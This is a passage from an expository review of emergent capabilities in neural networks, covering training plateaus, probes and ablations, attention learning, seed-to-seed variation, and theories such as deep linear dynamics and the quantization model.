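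If position i is secret, x_i appears twice in this product and cancels out, because its square is always 1, which leaves a product of k − 1 inputs. If position i is irrelevant, the product has k + 1 inputs. The shorter product correlates more strongly with whether the total is positive. For n = 5 and k = 2, the average is 0.1875 for the secret positions and −0.0625 for the others, so the first update raises the right weights and lowers the wrong ones. But a single neuron of this kind can't compute the label, so the secret positions stand out in the gradient before the network can use them.

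Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. It shrinks as n grows, roughly in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it above the noise takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. Their proof for ordinary two-layer networks requires special starting weights and very large batches. With other starting weights and small batches, the evidence is experimental.

They also analysed an idealised network to show why accuracy lags behind. The network divides its inputs into k blocks, each containing one secret position, computes a weighted sum for each block, and multiplies the sums. The weight on each secret position grows at a rate equal to the product of the other secret positions' weights. If k = 3 and all three weights equal w, then dw/dt = w². If w starts at 1, then w = 1/(1 − t).

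Suppose each block has 100 inputs. The 99 irrelevant weights stay at 1, and their inputs together add noise of about 10 in typical size. The weight on the secret position reaches 10 at t = 0.9. At t = 0.99 it reaches 99, which is large enough to outweigh all the noise. So 90% of the training time passes before the signal is as large as the typical noise. Barak and colleagues prove that, when k is at least 3 and n is large, such a network spends almost all its training time with an error rate of at least 49%.

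In their experiments, the largest change in any one weight since the start of training grew during the plateau, but it behaved differently when they trained a network on random labels. The growth begins long before accuracy improves, though it is not perfectly steady, since w in the formula above speeds up too. The plateau depends on the network as well as the task. In two wide network designs whose neurons raise their input to the power k, the error fell in roughly a straight line from the start.

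### Quiet features

The movement of the weights shows that a network is making progress, but not which intermediate results it can compute. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for these results in transformers trained on ten tasks, including binary addition and multiplication, searching a graph, and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. They trained 18,544 models and never repeated an example within a training run, so the networks could not first memorise the training set, as networks do in grokking.

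On six tasks, the best loss for a given amount of computing power clearly had two phases. As computing power increased, the loss stayed flat or fell gradually, then dropped rapidly. Single training runs had the same pattern. The drop was in the loss itself, so a threshold metric can't have caused it.

The team used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. In binary addition, for example, they tested whether a probe could read the carry at each position. They also ran probes on networks with random weights for comparison, because some information is readable even there. During the slow phase, probes could read several intermediate results, which the team calls quiet features. These include the carry and the next bit of the first number in binary addition, and the list of points still to explore in a graph search. In the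 addition task, the features for the first few positions generally became readable first. Other results, such as the running total used to find the largest sum, became readable only during or after the drop in loss.

Naidu and colleagues suggest that quiet features don't reduce the loss because these tasks require several results at once. In binary addition, for example, each bit of the answer depends on three bits, the two being added and the carry, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. This is sparse parity again, with k = 3. A network with the carry and only one of the two bits still has a 50% chance of getting the answer right.

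A probe can also read information that the network itself never uses, so probing alone can't show that a feature is part of the mechanism. Ablation tests this directly. The team changed the internal activity x just enough that the probe could no longer tell whether the feature was present:

new x = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) · w

Here w and b are the probe's weights and constant term. To check that the damage was specific to the feature, they also removed randomly chosen directions. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with removing a random direction.

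| Task | Carry removed | Next bit of the first number removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | −41.2 | 0.0 |
| 32-bit addition | −50.4 | −92.7 |
| 64-bit addition | −75.1 | −6.4 |
| 16-bit multiplication | −20.3 | −0.05 |

In 16-bit addition, a probe could read both the carry and the next bit, but only removing the carry made a difference. The network may not use the next bit in the form the probe found, or it may have another copy. Someone relying only on probes would have counted both features as parts of the mechanism. In graph search, removing the list of nodes to explore lowered accuracy by 43.6 points.

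These ablations are good evidence that the trained networks depend on the carry, but weaker evidence that the carry learned in the slow phase led to the drop in loss, because the team ablated networks that could already do the tasks. Many quiet features also again became harder to read after the drop, so a finished network may store the carry differently from a network on the plateau.

### Making a plateau longer or shorter

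In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers, copy the first one, and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. During the loss plateau, the network copied the first number correctly but tended to repeat one token for the rest of its answer. The share of attention on the correct positions was already rising gradually, and eventually went from almost zero to about 0.8.

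Gopalani and Hu then multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. Multiplying by 10 shortened the plateau, while multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. They also started new networks with parts copied from a trained one. Copying the attention weights and embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) almost eliminated the plateau. Copying the neuron layers didn't have this effect, and neither did copying the embeddings without the attention weights. Slow learning of attention was therefore the main cause of the delay on this task.

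They found the same repetitive outputs and nearly identical internal activity across positions very early in the training of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo-2. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the similarity between positions fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. This suggests that large models go through a similar early stage, but it doesn't show that later jumps in their abilities also follow hidden progress in attention. Barez and colleagues describe a closer parallel, in which a language model forms the attention circuits it uses to recall facts while its factual knowledge is at a plateau.

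### Having an ability and expressing it

A network on a plateau may have only part of a mechanism, or it may have a working ability that ordinary inputs don't trigger. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) compare the second case to the distinction in cognitive science between competence (having an ability) and performance (using it in a particular situation). For example, a bilingual person speaking one language still knows the other.

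In one experiment, researchers trained small image-generating models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked them for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. Early in training, a model typically drew one of the familiar combinations instead. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never learned to do it.

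The team then tried two interventions on saved checkpoints, without further training. One added or subtracted the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as "blue". The other exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for instance by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both worked in all five runs from about step 6,000, including the runs in which ordinary prompts never worked.

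The interventions probably didn't give the models a new ability, because neither worked on much earlier checkpoints, and two quite different methods began to work at about the same time. The team also took the module that processes the prompt from a finished model and patched it into earlier checkpoints. Ordinary prompts then worked from about step 6,000 too. This strongly suggests that the models could already draw small blue circles by then, and that they learned in the later steps to connect the prompt to this ability.

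Park and colleagues found a more extreme case with photographs of faces. After 2 million training steps, a model still couldn't produce women with hats from ordinary prompts, but it could when the team altered its internal activity.

They argue that the hidden ability itself appears suddenly, unlike the circuit in grokking. Their evidence is weaker, because they measured how often the interventions succeeded, which is also a score. The internal representation of colour could have improved gradually until an intervention could change the image from red to blue. The team also didn't identify a circuit, and most of their data were simple synthetic images.

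A similar gap between features and output occurs in modular addition. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. At successive checkpoints, they fitted a new output layer to the hidden features, using only the training examples, and tested it on other sums. The new layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did. Fitting a new layer is a larger intervention than exaggerating a prompt, because the layer learns from correct answers, but the test shows that the features were useful before the network used them well.

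During the 7,500 updates that the researchers had chosen in advance to examine, the training loss varied by less than 8% while accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90%. A flat training loss is therefore poor evidence that a network has stopped learning, at least with their training method, which moves the weights by a fixed distance however small the gradient is. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) describes an experiment in which freezing a network's deeper layers partway through training flattened a falling loss, and unfreezing them made a flat loss fall. The features kept improving in both cases.

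### The same algorithm with different heads

The inside of a network can also change while its behaviour stays the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. The circuits were for four simple tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

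The task they examined most closely was completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit for this works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Others use this information to direct attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less probable.

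Name-mover heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion training tokens in models of different sizes, at the same time as the ability or just before it. The models also learned the tasks at similar points in training, and above a certain size, larger models learned no faster.

Individual heads then changed roles, though performance hardly changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head, which helped continue sequences such as "11, 12", lost this role near the end of training, just as a different head took it over.

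To find out whether the algorithm had also changed, the team ablated the heads responsible for each of the three steps and compared the damage to the model's performance with the damage from ablating all the heads that could affect the same part of the circuit. The heads responsible for a step generally accounted for more than 50% of that total damage, and more than 70% for the final step. These shares stayed stable through the rest of training. The algorithm was also similar across model sizes, though the 160-million-parameter model did not use one type of head that the larger models used to detect repetition.

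*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports the same turnover for verb agreement. In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, two heads in layer 15 were responsible for almost all of the model's verb agreement early in training, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. No model studied had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000.

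Whether the inside of a network has changed therefore depends on the level of description. A list of the attention heads involved may be out of date after a few thousand training steps, while a description of the algorithm they carry out may still hold. Tigges and colleagues warn that this stability might not extend to harder tasks, which a network could solve in more ways. They also studied only one family of models, all trained on the same data.

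### Three kinds of jump

These experiments suggest a way to classify a jump, using checkpoints from before it happened:

| Kind of jump | State of the network before the jump | Test that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden inside and out | Little sign of the mechanism | Progress measures stay flat, and interventions fail unless they patch in parts from a later checkpoint |
| Gradual inside, sudden out | Some of the mechanism has formed | A progress measure rises during the plateau, and strengthening or weakening the growing part changes the plateau's length |
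| Present inside but not yet used | The ability already works | A change to the prompt or the internal activity produces the full ability without more training |

The image models are the clearest case of an ability that is present but unused. Sparse parity and the sums of neighbouring pairs belong in the gradual group. Quiet features probably belong there too, though nobody has shown that changing them during the slow phase changes when the loss drops.

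The best candidates for sudden change in both a network's internals and its behaviour come from language models. In BERT, attention to grammatical relations rose abruptly just before grammar scores did. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows one attention head in a 160-million-parameter language model whose performance on a task fell below chance and then recovered. At step 2,000, the head put 1% of its attention on the word it attends to in the finished model. At step 3,000, as performance recovered, it put 85% there. The measured strength of the head's output developed more gradually. It was still growing long after step 3,000, and by the end of training it was more than four times its value at that step. There was no checkpoint between steps 2,000 and 3,000, so even the change in attention could have been fairly smooth.

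Modular addition is hard to classify. The Fourier circuit forms gradually, but late in the plateau it performs better alone than the whole network does, so this is partly a case of an ability that is present but unused. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a network's activity that are both necessary and sufficient for addition modulo 53. It finds that, unlike the Fourier circuit, these directions form at the same time as test accuracy rises.

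The two results may not conflict. Ablating a part can't reduce accuracy on new sums while the network is still getting them wrong, so this test will tend to make a mechanism seem to form at the jump, even if most of it formed earlier. To detect the earlier growth, researchers have to test the part by itself, as restricted loss does, or strengthen it during the plateau and see whether the jump comes sooner.

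## Why does a capability appear in one training run and not in another?

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models with different abilities. This complicates comparisons between model sizes, because the larger model may have gained an ability that the smaller one could not learn, or it may only have had a luckier seed. In small language models, the unlucky runs seem mainly to lack certain attention patterns, which transformers learn slowly and at unpredictable times.

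### Two clusters of runs

Zhao and colleagues trained networks on two tasks, counting and addition, and tested them on longer examples than they had trained on. In the counting task, the network reads two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. Training sequences had up to 30 numbers, and test sequences had 60. In the addition task, training sums had up to 35 digits, and test sums had 40. The networks wrote their sums backwards, units first, with a marker for each digit's place, because earlier work had found that this helps with longer sums. At each network size, the team trained 250 networks on counting and 200 on addition, changing only the seed.

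At many network sizes, the runs on both tasks split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster, so the same experiment can seem to support opposite views of emergence. On counting, seed 93 produced a curve with a sharp jump, while seed 205 produced nearly a straight line. Researchers often reuse one seed at every size to make the comparison fairer, but the same seed gives networks of different sizes unrelated starting points because they have different numbers of weights.

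The exact-match metric could have created the clusters, so the team also used a continuous error score, taking the loss on the worst token in each correct answer and averaging it over the test examples. Averaging over all tokens would have hidden the failures, because wrong tokens are rare even in failed answers. The two clusters remained, though they were clearer for addition than for counting, where the failed runs had a wide range of losses.

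### How better odds become a jump

Suppose failed runs score 5% and successful runs score 90%, and the share of runs that succeed rises from 40% at one size to 60% at the next.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeed | 40% | 60% |
| Most common score | 5% | 90% |
| Average score | 39% | 56% |

If a small model learns a task in 40% of training runs and a larger one in 60%, someone who trains one model of each size has a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of seeing the small model fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like a threshold. There is also a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) of the reverse, in which the ability seems to vanish as models grow.

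Training more models doesn't remove the illusion if the researcher reports the median. With five runs at each size, the chance that the median jumps from 5% to 90% is 47%, and with hundreds of runs it is close to 100%. The average of many runs, however, rises by only 17 points. The addition experiment followed this pattern, and the average accuracy of its successful runs (those that got more than 20% of the sums right) also rose gradually.

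### The smallest network that can learn the task

In the addition experiment, among networks with eight attention heads per layer, no run succeeded with two layers, but some succeeded almost completely with three. Among networks with six layers, the same abrupt change occurred between one and two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret the sizes at which some runs began to succeed as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs at those sizes still failed, so a researcher who did only one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

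Two hundred failed runs don't prove that success is impossible. If each run had a 1.5% chance of success, all 200 would still fail about 5% of the time. The evidence for a real limit is stronger in counting, where one-layer networks of every width tested were nearly perfect at the trained length and all failed at twice that length.

Above the minimum size, a larger network can be less likely to learn a task. When the team widened four-layer networks trained to count, the share of successful runs first fell and then recovered, although the successful runs kept getting more accurate. A plot of average accuracy would make medium-sized networks look worse at counting only because fewer of them learn to count.

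### Multiple-choice questions and grammar

Zhao and colleagues looked for clusters in real language models, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, and tested it on MMLU. For each mixture, they repeated this 80 times with the smaller model and 20 times with the larger one.

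MMLU results again formed clusters, including when questions made up 10% of the training mixture. MMLU loss separated groups of low-scoring models that had similar accuracy, the opposite of what one would expect if the scoring had created the clusters. The distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak. The seed therefore had a large effect on MMLU performance but little on general language modelling.

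The ability that varied may have been narrow. MMLU requires both subject knowledge and the skill of answering in the required format, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden improvement to the formatting skill. Their method also can't show how much full training runs differ. Every copy kept most of the same pretrained weights, which may have made the runs more similar than full runs would be. Each copy also had to train random last layers to work with the pretrained ones, which ordinary training doesn't involve.

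A grammar experiment avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch, with 80 seeds per condition. The networks turned statements into questions. For "The cat that can't climb can jump", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary and gives "Can the cat that can't climb jump?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can't the cat that climb can jump?" All the questions in training fitted both rules, but other sentences in the data could favour one or the other.

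With three layers, most networks scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger networks were more systematic, and the random seed determined which rule they learned. The average score can also change abruptly. It rose from near zero to about 80% when sentences that favour the correct rule reached 10% of the relevant data.

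### The missing attention patterns

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same randomness in ordinary pretraining, using ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. They counted a capability as present if the model's most probable next token was correct at the final checkpoint. They defined the point of emergence as the midpoint between the first checkpoint at which that token was correct and the checkpoint before it.

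They tested four tasks, each with a single prompt:

| Task | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Finish a second run of "1 … 9" after reaching 8 | All ten seeds succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did |
| In-context repetition | Complete "atten" with "tion" when the word appears again | Appeared early, even in small models |
| Pattern completion | Give the next number in a numbered list | Appeared earlier in larger models |
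| Indirect object identification | Choose "Mary" as the person to whom John gave a drink | Often absent in most seeds at around 124 million parameters |

On each task, models of the same size acquired the ability at different times, and larger models acquired it earlier on average.

In their patching experiment, the team copied each head's attention pattern, one head at a time, from the checkpoint just after the ability appeared to the one just before, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. Patching the top 16 heads together made the ability appear one checkpoint earlier, while patching fewer had a weaker effect. In the copying task, two of these heads had changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing it on the previous token and on the token to copy. In the sentence about John and Mary, the final token had been attending strongly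 to "John", and one head shifted most of that attention to "Mary".

The team chose the heads by their effect on one prompt and then tested them together on the same prompt, which may exaggerate the result. The experiment also compares two moments in one successful run, so it doesn't show that a failed run with another seed would succeed if it had the right attention patterns.

All ten 410-million-parameter models passed the copying test, which used a single prompt, but only seven could copy every string when the team tried several. In one model, the lists of 16 important heads for two different strings had ten heads in common, while in another they had only two. The team suspects that one circuit does the copying and others control when it is used, and that these circuits develop at different times. Averaging scores over many strings might therefore show a more gradual rise.

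### One jump for each row

Nobody can specify the correct attention pattern for ordinary text in advance, so Baherwani and colleagues designed a task with a known one. The network reads 16 random bits and produces 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. The rule can be written as a table in which each row marks the three inputs that determine one output bit. For each output, the network has to find the right set of three positions among 560, and as in sparse parity, knowing two of the positions doesn't help.

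As a one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this task, its loss alternated between plateaus and drops. Measuring the loss on each output bit separately showed that every drop came from the model learning one row. In one case, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from attending almost evenly to attending to the correct positions for that row. Models trained with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

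If two such runs each stopped after learning eight rows, they would have the same average loss but could have completely different skills. This may explain why a language model's overall loss can barely depend on the seed while particular abilities depend on it heavily.

When the team added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions, the network learned all the rows smoothly and almost at once, so finding those positions was the slow part. It was slowest when about half the inputs mattered. If eight of the 16 inputs determine each output, there are 12,870 possible sets of positions. In that case, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus, but finished in under 1,000 with it.

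A longer context has a similar effect. In another task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Longer rows didn't make this pattern more complicated, but with 512 cells per row the network learned nothing in 10,000 steps. With the attention bonus, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at any length.

These tasks also suggest why larger models are more likely to learn a capability. Adding attention heads consistently helped, and the team guesses that each head searches separately, so having more makes it more likely that one finds the pattern. But making a model larger in other ways could hurt. On the 16-bit task, transformers with eight or twelve layers failed to learn in 10,000 steps what a one-layer model learned reliably.

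### Why attention is slow to focus

Gopalani and Hu showed that slow learning of attention prolonged the plateau on their task, but they did not explain why attention is slow to learn. They used a simplified form of attention to rule out one possible cause, the vanishingly small gradients that the standard formula can produce. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, offer an explanation based on feedback between two things the network has to learn.

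Their simplest model receives T random tokens, each a list of d numbers, and has to apply a fixed calculation to the last one. It must learn where to look and what to do with the information. At the start it attends to all the tokens equally, so the relevant one gets a share of only 1/T, and learning the calculation is slow. Meanwhile, looking at the right token brings no benefit until the network has learned some of the calculation. Let w measure progress on the calculation and a the extra attention score of the last token. Near the start:

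- dw/dt = (1 + a) / (T√d)
- da/dt = w / (T√d)

Each quantity speeds up the other. With 512 tokens, the relevant token starts with 0.2% of the attention. Without some small noise terms, the full equations give it about 0.25% halfway through the plateau, 0.8% nine-tenths of the way through and 5% at the 99% point. The network makes progress throughout, but almost all the visible improvement comes at the end.

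The length of the plateau grows in proportion to T√d, so doubling the context length T doubles its length. If the relevant token appears B times in the context, the plateau is about B times shorter, because the network's even attention already gives that information B times the weight. Repeating the same content across different training examples also shortens the plateau. The network first learns what to do with the repeated content, which draws its attention to the right position and so speeds up learning on everything else.

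Zucchet and colleagues tested these predictions on a task that requires an induction head. A transformer reads pairs of tokens, then must recall the partner of one of them. With twice as many pairs, the ability took nearly five times as long to appear, possibly because two attention patterns had to develop together. Repetition within the context made it appear up to four times sooner, and repetition across examples up to twice as soon. With too much repetition, the network learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent partner, that failed on data without repetition.

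The theory explains late, sudden improvement better than it explains differences between seeds. In the simplest model, with d = 64, ordinary variation in the random starting weights would change the length of the plateau by only about a tenth. A circuit with several interdependent parts might magnify such differences, but the theory doesn't establish this.

Some abilities also appear at predictable times. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that a simple formula accounted for 97% of the variation in when induction heads appeared, across six training set-ups with three seeds each. The number of updates needed was proportional to (batch size)^(−0.47) × (context length)^(−0.59), and ranged from about 800 to 20,000. Longer contexts reduced the number of updates, which seems to contradict Zucchet and colleagues, but each update then covers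 more text. By this formula, doubling the context increases the total tokens needed by about a third. Natural text also repeats itself, so a longer context gives the model more examples of copying to learn from.

### Late runs and runs that learn something else

A run can fail to acquire a capability because training stopped too soon. All the Pythia runs stop at the same step. If each run acquires a capability at a random time, and larger models tend to acquire it earlier, the share of runs that have it by the end will rise with model size, even if every run would eventually acquire it. Baherwani and colleagues found that timing does vary in this way, but nobody has continued the failed runs to see whether they would succeed.

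Zhao and colleagues found a different kind of failure. They trained their counting and addition networks until performance on the training lengths stopped improving. Further training does little to change a network that already fits all its training examples, even if its method fails on longer sequences. In the grammar task, the failed networks had learned a consistent rule that fitted every training question. More time may rescue a late run, but a run that has settled on another solution probably needs different data. Studying one kind of failure therefore teaches us little about how to prevent the other.

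### Repeated runs of larger models

Scores on whole benchmarks vary much less between seeds than these experiments might suggest. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, evaluated the same 50 Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues later used, and found only two with unusual final accuracy for their size. Both had suffered sudden spikes in loss during training. But the runs gave different answers despite their similar averages. Agreement between them settled at around 0.5, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical answers.

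Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that Pythia models trained with different seeds gave to every possible next token. The models grew less alike between about steps 256 and 2,000, as they began to use context, even though all were improving. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did. Predictions of common words and grammatical words agreed most, while predictions of rare words ended up less alike than before training. If rare skills behave like rare words, the seed should matter most for abilities that the training text seldom requires, and should matter less in larger models.

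Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained the largest models in these repeated-run studies for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). Their ten 7-billion-parameter models differed only in their starting weights. The typical spread between seeds was below one percentage point on 11 of 13 benchmarks, and the other two had very few questions. This is evidence against large, widespread differences between seeds at that size.

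It is much weaker evidence about jumps, because training stopped after 210 billion tokens, when the models still scored 26% on MMLU, about chance. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture jumped on MMLU at around 800 billion tokens, in both accuracy and a continuous metric, but the team trained it only once. The ten models already had some of the knowledge, since they scored 37% when the test compared the probabilities of the answers' full text instead of the letters A to D. This fits the suggestion that the jump on MMLU comes from learning the test's format.

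Nobody has filled this gap, mainly because training runs are expensive. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, notes that the seed can change benchmark accuracy by 2–4% in 1.3-billion-parameter models, and that the expense of industrial-scale training rules out systematic comparisons. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most of its models, the largest of which had 3.1 billion parameters, and describes even this as uncommon. Three runs can reveal a large difference in average loss, but they are too few to measure a success rate. Reliably distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 60% one takes nearly 100 runs at each model size.

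## Why would a network learn in steps?

Each training update changes a network's weights only slightly, so long plateaus followed by rapid gains need explaining. Theorists have offered four main explanations. The layers of a network may slow each other's learning at first, a network may gain many separate skills one at a time, an ability may need several skills that all have to work, or a complex solution may become preferable to a simpler one only after enough data. Each idea has a mathematical form that fits only some of the evidence.

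### Layers that speed each other up

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) analysed deep linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. Such a network multiplies its input by one table of weights and then multiplies the result by another, with no other operation in between. A single table could compute the same answers, but adding the second changes how the network learns.

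The training data contain patterns that link inputs to outputs, and the correlations in the data determine each pattern's strength, s. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives the example of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, with properties such as "can move" and "has petals". A strong pattern separates the animals from the plants, and weaker ones separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower.

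For one pattern, let a be the weight into the middle layer and b the weight out of it. The network has learned the pattern when ab = s. Gradient descent gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so when both start small, both grow slowly. If a and b are equal, their product u = ab follows an S-shaped curve:

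u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

Here u₀ is the starting value of u. The product reaches half its final value at about t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/u₀). With u₀ = 0.001, the timing for two patterns is:

| Strength | 10% of the pattern | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 3 | 0.97τ | 1.33τ | 1.70τ |
| s = 1 | 2.35τ | 3.45τ | 4.55τ |

The network learns 90% of the stronger pattern before it learns 10% of the weaker one, so its error falls in two separate steps even though every weight changes smoothly. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus but don't change how long each rise from 10% to 90% takes. With u₀ = 0.000001, the halfway points move to 2.49τ and 6.91τ.

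A network with one layer has no plateau. Its weight for each pattern approaches s along the curve s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so both weights reach half their final values at t = 0.69τ. Fixing b at 1 in the two-layer equations gives the same curve. This matches the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, where learning became smooth once the other parts of an induction circuit already worked. The equations of Zucchet and colleagues for attention contain the same kind of feedback as the two-layer equations.

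The theory also predicts a temporary error. Partway through training, a deep linear network raises its prediction that a salmon can fly, because it has learned what animals have in common but not yet what separates birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues prove that a one-layer network never makes this kind of error.

In simulations, the formula closely described linear networks that started from small random weights. It also reasonably approximated a network with curved (tanh) neurons on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues expect that agreement to depend on the problem.

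The theory's main weakness is that linear networks can't compute most of the things that make emergent capabilities interesting. In sparse parity, no single input correlates with the label, so every s is zero and the theory predicts that learning never starts, but Barak and colleagues' networks did learn it. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach towards networks with ordinary ReLU neurons, which output zero when their total input is negative, by analysing them as combinations of linear modules.

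Learning also happens in separate steps only if the patterns differ enough in strength. Patterns with s = 1 and s = 1.1 would reach their halfway points at 3.45τ and 3.18τ, so the two rises would merge into one.

### Many small skills and one smooth curve

The loss on all text falls smoothly, which seems hard to square with learning in steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the smooth curve is an average over a huge number of small steps. They make three assumptions:

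- A network either has a given skill or lacks it. They call these indivisible skills quanta.
- Networks acquire the most useful skills first.
- The frequency with which text requires the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant. This is a power law.

Suppose that each token depends on one skill, and that learning a skill lowers the loss on the tokens that depend on it from 1 to 0. A network with the n most common skills then has a loss equal to the combined frequency of all the others. Summing k^(−(α+1)) over every k above n gives approximately n^(−α)/α, so the loss is proportional to n^(−α).

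With α = 1, the loss is 0.058 after 10 skills, 0.0060 after 100 and 0.0006 after 1,000, which is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. Learning the hundredth skill lowers the average loss by only 0.00006, about 1% of what remains, which is too little to notice on a plot. But on the tokens that need that skill, the loss drops from 1 to 0.

The model gives one scaling law for size and another for training time, each of which needs one more assumption. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss falls more slowly, as S^(−α/(α+1)), where S is the number of training steps.

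Michaud and colleagues first built a task with this structure. It combined 500 sparse-parity problems whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, and part of each input specified which problem to solve. The loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped. These drops occurred roughly in order from the most to the least frequent problem, and the average loss followed a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the task required separate skills by design.

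They then measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of text. The average loss of the six smallest models, which start at 19 million parameters, followed a power law with α = 0.083. The seventh, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not fit the curve. These counts exclude the parameters that represent tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size, as the theory predicts for tokens that depend on a single skill. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes. This could be because those tokens need several skills, but a theory without discrete skills explains it just as well. They also tested only one model at each size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise.

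In the most direct test, researchers looked for the skills themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped those that would change the model's weights in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing continuations of number sequences.

If each group is a skill, the sizes of the groups should follow the power law too. The measured slope was −1.24, compared with −1.08 predicted from α = 0.083. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and count this as rough agreement, but 0.2 is more than twice that α. With α = 0.083, ten times as many skills would reduce the removable part of the loss by 17%. A slope of −1.24 means α = 0.24, which would make the reduction 42%. The test can't distinguish these two values of α. It also covers only skills that the smallest model already had.

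*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. In the paper's alternative, the Domino model, the network learns the n-th skill after a time proportional to n when training uses an adaptive method, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Loss then falls equally fast with the number of training steps and the number of parameters, which the paper describes as closer to published results.

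Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete. They also treat skills as independent, although one skill may well depend on another.

### Abilities that need several skills

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues start from this dependence in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023). They trained image-generating models on four kinds of object: large red circles, and three others that each differed from these in shape, colour or size. They then asked the models for combinations missing from the training data. The models could draw combinations one change away from a training example by about the 20th pass through the data, and small blue triangles, which were two changes away, by about the 40th.

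The experiment's score multiplies the probabilities that an image has the right shape, colour and size. If these are 0.95, 0.1 and 0.95, the product is 0.09, although the average is 0.67. This is the exact-match formula with skills in place of tokens. The average improved smoothly during training, while the product rose suddenly.

A simple model describes the timing. Suppose a network has a chance p of acquiring each skill at each step, independently of the others, and never loses a skill. The chance that it has all n skills after t steps is

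P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.01:

| Steps | One skill | Three skills | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The formula gives the chance that a training run has acquired the whole set of skills, not the accuracy of one model. In a single run, the combined ability would appear all at once, when the last skill is learned. The wait grows slowly with the number of skills. A run has an even chance of having one skill after 69 steps, ten skills after 269 and a hundred after 495.

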